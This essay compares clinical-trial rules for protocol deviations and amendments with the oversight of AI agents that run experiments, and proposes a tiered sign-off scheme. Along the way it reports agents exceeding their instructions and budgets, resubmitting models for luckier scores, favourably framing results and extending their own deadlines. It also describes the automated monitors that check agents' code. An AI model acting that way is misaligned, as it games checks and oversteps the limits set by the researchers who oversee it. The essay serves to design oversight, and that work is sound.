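Two hospital reviews counted deviations by class and got very different results. *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues, 2016) covers the deviation reports that a Mumbai hospital's ethics committees received between January 2011 and August 2014. *Impact of Protocol Amendments, Personnel Experience and Social Determinants of Health* (Cilley, Kaliaev and Malikova, 2025) covers 14 trials at a Boston hospital, all of products that combine drugs, devices or biological materials. Both reviews use the older label "major".

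| | Mumbai | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one reported deviation | 73 of 1,387 | 14 of 14 |
| Deviations | 447 | 671 |
| Deviations per participant in those studies | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| Major deviations | 323 (72%) | 9 (1.3%) |

Mumbai and Boston classified major deviations differently, so the counts don't show that Mumbai's researchers made far more serious mistakes. Jalgaonkar and colleagues counted every deviation involving safety, consent or eligibility as major, which accounts for 143 of the 323. They also counted any follow-up visit more than seven days late as major. In Boston, none of the 180 visits outside their window was classed as major. The nine major deviations there were three enrollments of ineligible patients, four uses of prohibited medication and two problems with the product under test.

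The difference is clearest for missed procedures. The Mumbai team classed 84 of 92 missed assessments (91%) as major. In Boston, staff skipped a procedure or did it late 228 times, and none of these counted as major. Applying Mumbai's 91% to those 228 would raise Boston's share of major deviations from 1.3% to about 32%. This estimate is rough because the two categories don't match exactly, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the definitions.

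Some of the rest probably comes from minor deviations in Mumbai that nobody reported. Even in the company-sponsored trials there that reported any deviations, the rate was 0.36 per participant, about a ninth of Boston's. If sites report only their more serious problems, a high share of the reported deviations will be major.

The Mumbai audit has stronger evidence of under-reporting. Half of the 126 company-sponsored trials reported at least one deviation, but only 5 of the 818 student dissertations did. The students may have run simpler studies, but it is hard to believe that 813 of them followed their protocols perfectly. Four of the five deviations in dissertations came to light because the committee spotted them in a completion report and told the researcher to report them. The audit suggests that company trials reported more because sponsors send monitors, whereas dissertations have no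 such checks. Reports from company trials also tended to arrive in batches, which suggests that investigators reported deviations only after a monitor had found them.

Reports were also slow, with a median delay of 94 days, although this figure comes from only the roughly 10% of reports that gave the date of the deviation. For 70 of the 323 major deviations, the investigator's only remedy was a promise to take more care in future. In nearly every study, the same kind of deviation happened again after the investigator had described a remedy.

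Neither review shows how often trials in general have important deviations. The Boston reviewers worked at the hospital they studied and took the low number of major deviations as a sign of good management. They may be right, but the number depends too heavily on how "major" is defined to show this alone. The Mumbai figures are more than a decade old and come from one institution. Still, they are a good reason to be wary of any scheme that relies on people to report their own deviations without anyone checking.

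### The international standard and Europe's serious breaches

The principles and main annex of E6(R3) took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The sponsor sets the criteria for which deviations are important in each trial, using almost the same definition as E3(R1). Investigators must document every deviation, but they only have to explain the important ones and, where applicable, take steps to prevent a recurrence. An earlier version, which Jalgaonkar and colleagues quote, required investigators to document *and explain* any deviation. The ICH has therefore kept the complete record while reducing the writing required for trivial deviations.

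The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 has a separate category, the serious breach, for breaches likely to significantly affect participants' safety and rights or the reliability and robustness of the data. The sponsor must notify the member states concerned without undue delay, and no later than seven days after learning of the breach. The biostatistics blog post *Comparison of “Serious Breach” (EMA) vs “Important Protocol Deviation” (FDA)* (2025) compares the two categories.

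The main difference is that an important deviation "may" have a significant effect, while a serious breach must be "likely" to have one. If a site forgets one patient's day-14 pain score, the deviation is important but unlikely to make the whole trial unreliable. If the site invents pain scores for half its patients, it has almost certainly committed a serious breach. A stricter test makes sense for the most urgent reports, because a regulator who got an urgent notice about every missed score would soon stop treating the notices as urgent.

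A serious breach can also be a breach of the regulation itself, so a lapse that the FDA would not count as a protocol deviation could still require urgent notice in Europe. Anyone who uses the FDA's narrower definition needs another way to report serious problems that the protocol doesn't mention.

### What differs when an agent runs the study

Most experiments run by research agents have no patients. At least two in five of the major deviations in the Mumbai audit (134 of 323) would therefore have no direct counterpart, because they concerned safety or consent. Many of the others have clear counterparts. An agent that assigns the easier test problems to its preferred method breaks the randomization scheme, and one that drops failed runs without permission changes the eligibility criteria. The safety half of the definition still applies when an experiment could harm people who aren't part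 of it.

Agents also work much faster than hospitals. Leaving minor deviations until a monitor's next visit is reasonable in a trial that lasts for years. But in the 94 days that a typical report took to reach the Mumbai committee, the teams of agents in the Anthropic study could have completed 47 consecutive 48-hour runs. Small changes could add up to a material one and reach a finished paper before anyone had looked at them. However, software can log every edit an agent makes as it happens, whereas a hospital relies on someone noticing that a test is missing. A person or program still has to compare the log with the protocol to find the deviations.

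The biggest difference is that an agent's deviations are mostly choices. The FDA describes clinical deviations as "generally unintentional" and notes that people commonly discover them afterwards. The clinical classes are therefore mostly used to classify deviations that have already happened, while sign-off requires someone to classify a change before it takes effect.

Clinical trials have stricter rules for departures that investigators choose. In a drug trial, an investigator who wants to enroll one patient above the age limit should get the sponsor's approval and must get the ethics board's, except in an emergency. This applies even to departures that seem minor. The rules for medical devices are closer to a system of tiers. Outside emergencies, every planned departure needs the sponsor's prior approval, and those that may affect the study's scientific soundness or participants' rights,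 safety or welfare also need approval from the FDA and the ethics board.

The FDA expects deliberate deviations from the protocol to be rare, and their rarity makes it practical to review each one. It advises sponsors to limit them by building flexibility into the protocol, for instance with wider visit windows and fewer unnecessary entry criteria.

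## Changes authorized in advance

A pre-authorized change is one people have allowed beforehand within stated limits, so it needs a record but no new approval. Medical research has several such arrangements, and a lighter form of review for small changes that still need a second opinion. They differ mainly in who decides whether a change falls within the limits, and when.

### Ranges instead of fixed values

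A visit on day 15 is a deviation if the painkiller trial's protocol requires patients to return on day 14, but not if it allows days 12 to 16. The FDA advises sponsors to build flexibility into protocols, including the rules on prohibited medicines. For example, a sponsor might not need to exclude people for taking a certain medicine very briefly if that affects neither their safety nor the measured benefit. When investigators ask for exceptions, the FDA advises the sponsor to consider amending the protocol so that every site follows the same rule.

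A choice within an authorized range isn't a deviation, but it can still affect the results. Suppose again that pain fades by 0.1 points a day without treatment. If everyone on the drug returns on day 16 and everyone on the placebo on day 12, the timing alone makes the drug look 0.4 points better. No deviations are recorded, because every visit was within the range. Sponsors should therefore record the actual day even when any day in the range is acceptable. Before widening a range, they can also calculate how much the result would shift if every choice fell at the end that favors the drug.

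An agent's protocol can use ranges too, but it should say when the agent has to choose a value. "Between 20 and 30 runs" is harmless if the agent picks a number before it sees any scores. If the agent can check the scores after each run from the 20th onward and stop when it likes the result, it gets eleven chances at a false positive.

### Notice within five days

US rules for trials of medical devices let a sponsor make some changes first and tell the FDA afterwards. Congress allowed this in a 1997 law, and the FDA's *Medical Devices; Investigational Device Exemptions* added it to the regulations. The current text, *Supplemental applications* in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), provides four routes for changes.

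| Change to a device trial | FDA approval first? | When the FDA hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Most changes to the plan | Yes | Before the change |
| Protocol changes that meet the three conditions below | No | Within 5 working days of the change |
| Minor changes to such things as monitoring procedures or consent materials, under the same conditions | No | In the annual report |
| Emergency departures to protect a participant's life or physical well-being | No | Within 5 working days of the sponsor learning of it |

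To qualify for the five-day notice, a protocol change must not affect the validity of the data, or the balance of risk and benefit on which the FDA approved the protocol. It also must not affect the scientific soundness of the plan, or the rights, safety or welfare of the participants. (Some changes to the device itself qualify under a separate test.)

The sponsor first judges whether a change qualifies, and it needs "credible information" to support that judgment, which can include published research, an investigator's recommendation or data from the trial itself. The notice must identify which parts of the protocol changed, explain why the change does not significantly affect the design or the planned statistical analysis, and summarize the evidence that participants are unaffected. Writing this down is a useful check on the sponsor's judgment, since a weak argument is easier to spot on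 paper.

The rule waives only the FDA's approval, so a change normally still needs the ethics board's.

Two features of the five-day notice would cause trouble if a team copied them for a research agent. Five working days usually span a week, and an agent could finish 336 half-hour runs in that time. A deadline tied to the experiment would work better, such as notice before the next batch of runs or before anyone opens the results. Using trial data as evidence for a change is the other problem. It makes sense when a device needs a small fix, but an agent that can justify a change with its own results has already seen how the change will affect them. A team could accept error logs and pilot data as evidence and rule out scores from the main experiment.

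### Lighter review by an ethics board

The Common Rule is the main US federal policy for protecting people in research. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an ethics board to have at least five members and normally to review research at a meeting attended by a majority of them. For minor changes to approved research, the board can instead use an expedited procedure, in which the chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can approve the change or require modifications. Only the full board can reject it. The board must also have a way to tell its other members what the reviewers approved.

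Letting a single reviewer approve a change but not refuse it protects researchers from a hostile reviewer. It gives less protection against a careless one, although the other committee members can see the approval afterwards. The opposite rule may be better for research agents, because a wrong approval can spoil the study, while an agent whose request is wrongly refused usually loses some time and continues under the existing plan. A team could let any reviewer refuse a change but require a second person to approve doubtful ones.

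The Common Rule doesn't define "minor". In 2011 an advisory committee to the US health department, HHS, complained that two offices had interpreted the term differently. The FDA had said that a change is not minor if it increases the risk to participants, while the department's research-protection office had said that a change is not minor if it would materially affect the assessment of risks and benefits. A change that slightly increased risk could therefore be minor under the research-protection office's reading but not under the FDA's. The committee recommended a single definition, under which a minor change does not materially increase risk or decrease benefit or scientific merit.

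Its examples include replacing a statistician with an equally qualified one, changing the order of questions in a psychology questionnaire, and enrolling 105 people instead of 100. These are reasonable for a board whose main job is to protect participants, but some could affect the findings. The order of questions can alter the answers. Suppose also that a researcher tests for an effect with 100 people, finds nothing, adds five more and tests again. If there is no effect, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 6%, and it keeps rising with repeated additions and tests. A team that borrows the committee's list should first remove the changes that are minor only when nobody has seen the results.

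### Approving the plan for a change

The fourth arrangement comes from the rules for selling medical devices rather than testing them. AI software may need repeated changes after it goes on sale, such as retraining on new data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on how a manufacturer can get such changes authorized in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the December 2024 edition it replaced recommended that a plan describe the intended modifications, assess their impact, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them.

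McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's summary, explains that a change control plan can spare manufacturers a new submission each time they want to make a significant modification. The FDA has already reviewed how the manufacturer will make and test the change, whereas the five-day notice lets a sponsor skip prior approval because the change doesn't affect anything important.

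Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects hospitals to buy new brands of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the software on images from each new brand, testing it on 2,000 images never used for training, and releasing the update only if the software still finds at least 92% of fractures on every brand. The authorization wouldn't cover an update that found only 90% on one of the brands.

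Research teams could use the same structure for material changes that they can foresee. A protocol might say that if a company retires the model under study, the agent may switch to a named replacement, but only if the two models give the same answer on at least 190 of 200 pilot questions. The agent would have to collect the original model's answers before the study begins, while the model is still available. If the replacement falls short of the threshold, the agent stops and asks. The switch still gets the sign-off it would normally need, but in advance. This approach only covers changes that somebody predicts, and many of the faults that disrupt experiments are surprises.

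### Acting first in an emergency

All of these rules have an exception for immediate danger. Under both the Common Rule and the FDA's regulations, an investigator may change a study without the ethics board's approval when necessary to eliminate an "apparent" immediate hazard to participants. A doctor who thinks a dose is poisoning a patient can therefore stop it without waiting for proof or a board meeting.

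Emergency changes are reported afterwards. In a drug trial, the FDA must receive an amendment and the ethics board must receive notice. In a device trial, the investigator must notify the sponsor and the board within five working days of the emergency. Under the FDA's draft guidance, an emergency change made before the board approves it still counts as a protocol deviation. This makes sense even when the change was justified, because the data are just as incomplete whether a doctor stopped the drug for a good reason or a bad one.

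An agent needs a similar exception. If a training run starts sending requests to outside servers, the agent should shut it down immediately and then report what it did. The exception should cover little beyond stopping. If the agent may also restart the experiment in a "safer" form, it has permission to redesign the study whenever it sees a hazard. Stopping can also bias results if the agent tends to find hazards in runs that are going badly. The team should keep the data from every stopped run and have a person decide whether to resume.

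Stopping can also be unsafe. In a chemistry laboratory, cutting power halfway through a procedure could create a hazard. The emergency stop in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the laboratory study mentioned earlier, blocks new measurements but lets one already running finish.

### An agent that may edit one file

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) gives an agent a lot of freedom within a narrow boundary. The task is to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Shin asked the agent to improve one method, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. The method has two settings, and nobody had found a good rule for choosing them in real time.

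The design uses four files: the instructions, an evaluator, a script and a log. The evaluator fixes the data, the sample period, the information available at each date and the scoring rule. The script turns the forecasts into a single number and is the only file the agent may edit. The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator and records the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. It can make up to roughly 200 attempts without asking anyone.

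Some limits are enforced more strictly than others. The evaluator gives the script only past data, so it doesn't receive the figures it is trying to predict. Nothing in Shin's setup prevents edits that break the rule against changing other files, although the records would reveal them. The budget was enforced even less strictly, because a program blocked new sessions after 200 attempts but let the current one continue. The three runs made 232, 228 and 201 attempts.

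The instruction "Do not try to combine with other methods" was the weakest limit, because no simple program can check whether the agent followed it. All three runs eventually went beyond choosing the two settings. Run 2 switched to a different method, which ranked forecasters by their recent accuracy, took the median of the best ones and corrected it by 80% of the latest error. The same instructions told the agent to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas, so it was not entirely to blame.

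Shin calls this drift, meaning that a search stays within the limits a machine can check but exceeds the ones the researcher had in mind. Anyone who reads the log can see drift, but the log doesn't alert anyone, so in practice the agent was authorized to do whatever the evaluator would accept.

### A laboratory that checks each request

The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* chooses which samples to measure on a real instrument. The experiment compared ways of making an organic dye in 28 small wells on a plate. The researcher approved in advance the objective, the measure of success, the method, the injection volume, the list of permitted wells and the budget, which was a number of injections (each injection measures one sample).

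The agent has no direct access to the instrument. It sends each request to software that checks it against the approved limits, and a second program on the instrument's computer checks it again. If either check fails, the agent gets an error message explaining why. This arrangement is stronger than Shin's because it stops forbidden actions before they happen. It also let the researchers intervene less. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, they sent no messages while the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

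The software refused or deferred 12 requests during the campaign, out of 465 actions the agent took with its tools. Most of the 12 conflicted with work already queued or under way, such as a request for a well already in the queue or an instrument in use by another session. One tried to measure a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its budget. This is reassuring about the agent, but it means the campaign did not really test the limits that matter most to the science.

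A person made the only change to the approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. The campaign ended up using exactly 20 injections. The researcher was entitled to raise the limit, but when a system can't process legitimate amendments, users learn to bypass it, and later readers can't easily tell a legitimate database edit from an improper one.

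### When permitted changes add up to a search

Ranges and limits restrict each change separately, so they don't limit how many combinations an agent can try. Suppose a protocol lets an agent choose among three settings for the model's randomness, three limits on answer length, three prompt wordings and two rules for extracting answers. These choices allow 54 versions of the experiment, and the agent can run them all and report the best result without deviating from the protocol. If there is no real effect, the versions are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 94% (1 − 0.95⁵⁴). The true figure would be lower because some versions share data, but it would still be far above 5%.

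In Shin's third run, the search kept 45 improvements to the starting script, which together cut the typical forecast error from 1.504 to 1.216. The average improvement was only about 0.4% of the starting error, so a reviewer who looked at any one of them would probably have approved it.

A limit on the number of attempts helps only if it is low or if the statistical test accounts for it. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a false positive is practically certain in 200 independent attempts. With five attempts, the chance is still about 23%, but it drops to about 5% if the team lowers the threshold to 0.01. This correction assumes that the agent commits to its five analyses before seeing the data. An agent that explores the data first can pick the five analyses with the most favorable results out of hundreds. The limit also has to cover the whole project. Shin's budget was about 200 attempts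 per run, but the three runs made 661 in total, and someone who reported only the best run would have been selecting from all 661.

Limits can also change how an agent works. The researchers at the chemistry laboratory later replayed their data with different injection budgets. When the agent had fewer injections than wells, it typically found the best well at around its seventh injection. When it had enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection. They tried the full budget only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but a team should treat the budget as part of the experimental design.

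### Testing the winner on new data

The other remedy is a held-out sample, which is data the agent cannot see or use during its search. If a researcher tests only the winning version, once, on this sample, the chance of a false positive is back to 5%, whether the agent tried 54 versions or 54,000.

Shin's search used data up to the end of 2016. After the search finished, he assembled data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and scored the winning scripts on them. The table gives each script's error relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

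| | Attempts | Search period | Held-out period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three runs lost much of their advantage in the held-out quarters, and Run 3 lost all of it. Without those quarters, Run 3 would have looked like a 19% improvement. The test is less conclusive about Runs 1 and 2. Shin reports that they continued to outperform the standard benchmarks. Their raw scores did, but 36 quarters is a small sample, and the p-values against the simple average are 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, Run 3's figure changed from 1.09 to 0.96, so the results don't establish that it is worse than the average either.

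A held-out sample also becomes a weaker check each time an agent reuses it. If an agent tests ten worthless ideas on it, revising after each failure, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the results are independent. The sample may not be unseen, either. Shin's agent ran on a language model released years after most of the held-out quarters, and Shin warns that the model may have absorbed information about them in training. A mistake in the scoring code will usually affect both samples, and the held-out data will then confirm the wrong answer.

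Held-out data also can't show whether the agent did what it was told. Run 3 stayed closest to the method that Shin had asked the agent to tune, and it did worst on the held-out quarters. Run 2 abandoned that method and did best. Run 2 is a success if the goal is a good forecast, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the original method can work in real time. If the goal is to learn that, replacing the method was a material change that a person should have approved.

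## A tier scheme for experiments run by AI agents

The four-tier scheme below is an illustration, not a published standard. A team would adapt it to its own experiment and write it into the protocol before work starts.

| Tier | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Makes the change and records it | Nothing, unless they audit the log later |
| Notify and continue | Makes the change, sends a short notice and keeps working | Reads the notice by a set point, such as before anyone opens the results, and can reverse the change |
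| Hold for sign-off | Pauses the step that the change affects and carries on with the rest | Approves or refuses the change |
| Stop and register a new plan | Stops the study, or withdraws the change and finishes under the old plan | Decides whether a new study is worth running and approves its plan |

A hold pauses only one step. If an agent asks to change how it scores answers, it can keep training models while it waits, and the hold doesn't delay the experiment if someone replies before the training ends.

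"Stop" is for changes so large that the old plan no longer describes the study. The team keeps its existing data, reports them under the old plan and tests the new plan on new data. An agent can avoid a stop by withdrawing its proposal and finishing the study as planned, which is usually the right choice when the only problem was a disappointing result.

### Choosing a tier

Five questions set the tier:

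1. Does the change touch the hypothesis, the primary measure, the data that count, the comparison or the stopping rule?
2. Has anyone, including the agent, seen results?
3. Could the change favor the hypothesis?
4. Can someone undo it?
5. Does it widen the agent's access or spending?

What the change touches and whether anyone has seen results give a starting tier.

| | Nobody has seen results | Someone has seen results |
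|---|---|---|
| Touches none of the five parts | Log | Log |
| Makes the study follow the plan on one of them | Notify | Hold |
| Changes the plan on one of them | Hold | Stop |

Fixing a script that skips every tenth question makes the study follow the plan, while deciding to ask half as many questions changes the plan. Both kinds of change move up a tier once results are visible, because the agent could then choose a change for its effect on the finding.

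A repair can determine the result even if nobody has seen any data. It still needs only a notice because the protocol pre-authorizes such repairs, provided the agent tests them on pilot data and saves the raw outputs. The reviewer can object at any time before anyone opens the results.

The other questions can only raise the tier. If a change could favor the hypothesis, a log entry becomes a notice and a notice becomes a hold. This rule covers choices that change none of the five parts. In one run that Fujimura reports, the agent's draft abstract led with the largest of four estimates. The agent could do this without altering any data or analysis, but a person should hear about it.

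An agent needs human sign-off before making a change that nobody can undo. For example, if it deleted trained models to free disk space, the team could never test them again.

A change that widens the agent's access or spending also waits for sign-off, even if it has no effect on the findings. Ideally, the agent can't change these limits itself. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The extra time was trivial, but the same mistake with a budget could be expensive.

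### A locked test of a training method

Suppose an agent is testing whether a training method lowers deception in a small language model. This fictional study borrows its setup from the deception experiments of Chen and colleagues, who use "deception" to mean that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. For instance, it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but answers Sydney when the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear.

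The locked specification fixes the five parts as follows.

- **Hypothesis:** the method lowers deception on the main questions and on a held-out benchmark that nobody opens until the end.
- **Comparison:** five pairs of training runs. In each pair, one copy of the model trains on 2,400 examples built with the method and the other on 2,400 ordinary examples. Both use the same random seed.
- **Primary measure:** the share of deceptive answers to 200 questions. A second language model, the judge, writes a verdict on each answer, and a parser extracts the word "honest" or "deceptive".
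- **Data:** every answer with a verdict counts.
- **Stopping rule:** the study ends after five pairs.

Here are ten changes the agent might want to make.

| Change | Results seen? | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process each batch of 16 examples as four groups of 4 instead of two groups of 8, to save memory | No | Log | Each update still uses the same 16 examples |
| Cut the batch from 16 examples to 8 | No | Hold | The model gets 300 updates instead of 150, which is a different training method |
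| Rerun a crashed training run with the same seed and code | No | Notify | The plan calls for this run, but a person should see how often runs crash and in which group |
| Switch to faster code for attention, the step in which a model relates words to one another | No | Hold | Faster code can corrupt the training of this model |
| Fix a parser that misses some verdicts | No | Notify | The fix makes the code follow the plan, and nobody can have chosen it for its effect |
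| Make the same parser fix | Yes | Hold | The agent may know which way the fix moves the result |
| Replace the judge model after its maker retires it | No | Hold | The new judge may be stricter or more lenient |
| Open internet access to download a software package | No | Hold | The change widens the agent's access |
| Drop the one seed on which the method did worse | Yes | Stop | The change alters which data count and favors the hypothesis |
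| Swap the held-out benchmark for another one | Yes | Stop | The agent could pick a benchmark that the method passes |

The list overrepresents difficult cases. Trivial changes would probably be much more common in a real log. For example, the instructions for Fujimura's five runs differed only in their version labels and run numbers.

An agent could describe either batch change as "reduced the batch size to fit in memory". Splitting the batch into smaller groups changes only how much the computer handles at once, and the update is the same apart from rounding, but halving the batch doubles the number of updates. A log entry should therefore give the number of examples per update before and after the change, so a reviewer can tell which change the agent made.

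The attention change also looks like routine engineering, but one of the human researchers who proposed methods for the Anthropic study warned that, on this family of models, faster attention code omits a step that limits extreme values and so corrupts the training. A rule that put all speed improvements in the log-only tier would let this change through unchecked. Like the rewrite for eight processors described earlier, the change needs matching pilot outputs before it can go in that tier.

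Dropping a seed can change the result substantially in a study this small. Suppose the method lowers deception by 6, 5, 7 and 5 percentage points in four pairs and raises it by 3 points in the fifth. The average improvement is 4 points, with a p-value of about 0.09. Without the fifth pair, the average is 5.75 points and the p-value is about 0.001. Even if there is a good reason to distrust that pair, such as a training run that visibly broke down, this study's main result should include all five pairs. The agent can describe the problem in the paper and propose an exclusion rule for the next study.

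Replacing the held-out benchmark can also change the question a study tests. Chen and colleagues require a held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the main ones on different material. They consider lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie to be different mechanisms, and a fix for one need not work on the other. If the agent replaced a benchmark of pressured lies with one of instructed lies, the study could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its hypothesis.

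### A parser fix after the results

The parser fix is harder to classify than it looks. Suppose the parser reads only the first word of the judge's reply. When the judge opens with a comment, as in "Overall, I would call this honest", the parser finds no verdict, and the analysis omits that answer.

Each group has 1,000 answers. The parser misses 20 verdicts in the ordinary group and 100 in the group trained with the method. It misses more in the trained group because the method teaches the model to correct a false claim before doing what the user asked, and the judge tends to comment on such mixed answers before giving its verdict. Among the answers whose verdicts the parser could read, 392 of 980 (40%) are deceptive in the ordinary group and 324 of 900 (36%) in the trained group.

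Now the agent fixes the parser. The fix is correct, but its effect on the measured improvement depends on how many of the recovered answers are deceptive. Suppose 8 of the 20 recovered answers in the ordinary group are deceptive, so its rate stays at 40%. If 20 of the 100 recovered answers in the trained group are deceptive, that group's rate falls to 34.4% and the improvement grows from 4 points to 5.6. If 60 are deceptive, the rate rises to 38.4% and the improvement shrinks to 1.6 points.

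A reviewer should therefore decide whether the fix is right without knowing which way it moves the result. The agent can send the new code and the 120 missed replies, with nothing to show which group each came from. If the reviewer approves the fix, the paper should report the result with and without it.

The tier also depends on how the team worded the protocol. If the protocol makes the judge's verdict decisive, the old parser failed to follow the plan, and the fix needs a hold. But if the protocol specifies that the parser reads the first word and drops everything else, the parser did what the team planned, so the same fix changes the plan after results are visible and calls for a stop.

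This seems to penalize the team that wrote the more precise protocol, but only slightly, because the experiment is quick to repeat. Training takes about 30 minutes per model in the Anthropic study, so ten new models would take about five hours on one graphics processor. The team could report the first result as planned, register the corrected parser and repeat the experiment with new seeds, preferably on new questions. Agents' experiments can often be repeated this way, unlike most clinical trials, so a scheme for agents can use the stop tier more freely.

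### A judge that the agent can no longer use

When a company retires the judge model, the team can't carry out the plan as written. Chen and colleagues handled a milder version of this problem while building their benchmarks. When a benchmark relied on a specially trained judge and took too long to run, they replaced the judge with a stronger model and checked that the new judge reproduced the original grading.

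A replacement judge can agree with the old one on most answers and still distort the comparison between groups. Suppose the two judges grade 200 pilot answers, 100 from each group, and agree on 190. If the ten disagreements are spread evenly across the groups and in both directions, they will do little harm. But if all ten are in the trained group, and the new judge labels answers "honest" that the old one labeled "deceptive", that group's deception rate drops by 10 points, more than twice the 4-point effect in the example. The agent should report disagreements by group and direction, and the reviewer should look at those figures first.

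The safest course is usually to save every answer and have the new judge regrade them all. If that isn't possible, both models in a pair should at least have the same judge. The study compares models within pairs, so a stricter judge for the last two pairs adds noise but doesn't necessarily favor either group. Switching judges halfway through a pair could make its two models appear to differ when they don't.

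If the judge becomes unavailable after results are visible, the agent could try several replacements and propose the one that gives the largest improvement. The change therefore starts as a stop. The team can't finish under the old plan without the judge, but it can report the completed pairs as an unfinished study and begin again with a new one. If the protocol authorized a replacement in advance, as in the previous section, and set the required agreement for each group separately, the change would need only a notice.

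### One tier with a machine reviewer

Under the approval system in the Anthropic study, an agent writes a short paper before training a model. The paper gives the reasons for the method, at least five related works, the training objective as an equation, the data and the training settings. The agent also declares any outside models it used and confirms that it used no benchmark data. The system freezes the text before any results exist and later posts it unchanged beside the score, so the agent can't revise its reasoning to fit the outcome.

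Two automated monitors then read the agent's code. One checks it against three rules:

- The training data must not come from the agent itself or from any frontier model.
- The agent must not use benchmark data in any form.
- No model larger than the one in training may generate data.

The other monitor compares the code with the paper. It rejects code that does anything "materially different" from the description, and papers that omit a detail a reader would need to repeat the run, such as the objective, how the agent built the data or a training setting. Any edit to the code after the monitors have read it requires fresh approval, and the scoring program won't accept a model without it.

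Under the four tiers, every code edit is a hold with a machine reviewer. Splitting a batch into smaller groups would need the same approval as replacing the training objective. No person has to read the requests, so this doesn't waste anyone's time, and it stops an agent from getting an important edit through by calling it minor. But the monitor that compares the code with the paper still has to decide each time whether an edit is material.

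The system freezes each method but not the project as a whole. After seeing a score, the agent writes a new paper and tries again, so registering a new plan is routine. The agents made 163 proposals for deception alone. Protection against lucky findings comes mainly from limits on the agents' access. The agents can't read the held-out data, which belong to a separate user account, and the scoring program returns only summary numbers. An agent could not swap the held-out benchmark, but it could still resubmit the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which was the most common kind of cheating the researchers found.

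On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, so the search results were not all flukes. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to test further. They note that this made the benchmark part of the selection, and they used a separate audit as the final test.

The monitors check the agents' code but not the researchers' code. If the scoring program had a faulty parser, every method could pass both monitors and still get a wrong score. In the deception example, the changes that matter most are to the judge, the parser and the held-out benchmark. People make those changes in the Anthropic study, so a team that copies its approval system would still need tiers for them.

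*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI-assisted research in general. Each task comes with a contract that lists the files the agent may change, the outputs it must produce and the claims it may not make. The agent works freely within the contract but can't alter the main research question or what would count as refuting it. Invalid outputs stay on record. Xia and Wang keep these rules outside the agent's conversation because an agent that maintains its own checklist could rewrite it, or lose part of it when software shortens a long conversation. Fujimura's agents made their deadline mistakes after this kind of shortening.

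### Numbered amendments in a study of AI auditors

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports studies of how well AI models find faults in code, results and data. An AI agent designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, so they show how amendments work when an agent does most of the research.

Dong numbers each planned change and records what was known at the time. If a change followed an early look at results, Dong discusses whether it could have favored the hypothesis. These entries answer two of the five questions above. Dong separately lists deviations discovered only later, such as a spending limit too low to cover the plan, and does not count them as amendments.

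In the studies of general-purpose code, the team committed every amendment to the record before the step it governed. In the science studies, two amendments were late. The team committed one together with the rebuilt test items it was meant to govern, and the other after two pilot readings that it covered. Dong lists both as errata, so readers can see that these amendments were not committed in advance.

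Several of the changes fit the tiers well. In one study, an AI auditor read short reports of calculations, some sound and some with planted faults. During a pilot, it objected to reports that were supposed to be sound because no file performed the calculation they described. The auditor was right, so the team added the missing script, discarded the pilot readings and checked that the script reproduced the run log exactly for all 74 items. Under the scheme, this would be a notify change because the main readings had not begun.

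Another repair came after the results were in. An AI reviewer found that one study had wrongly excluded a case. Restoring it changed the main finding from 9 of 31 cases to 9 of 32, and the effect from 29.0 to 28.1 percentage points. The scheme would hold such a repair for human sign-off, even though this one barely changed the result.

A much larger shift came after the team repaired a rating sheet. Dong wanted to know whether auditors more often missed faults that the task description had left open. A model rated each fault, but for 42 of the 53 faults in the comparison group, the sheet gave no example of an input on which the code failed, and the model answered "cannot tell" for all 42. The gap between the groups fell from 54.2 points to 19.8 after the team rebuilt the sheet and had the model rate every fault again. The repair may not account for the whole difference, since the ratings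 were also new. But the plan had already ruled out any result with too many "cannot tell" answers, so the larger figure would have been rejected even if nobody had noticed the empty entries.

In the same programme, Dong closed a study on a second set of programming tasks after three runs and about $82 in spending, with no result to report. The code that prepared the tests had cut off part of the text, making it unusable on all 300 tasks, and the repair introduced a new fault on 26 of them. A third, clean run reproduced five of the six surprising findings from the second run, but the team's registered criterion required all six. An agent judging its own work could easily have argued that five was close enough.

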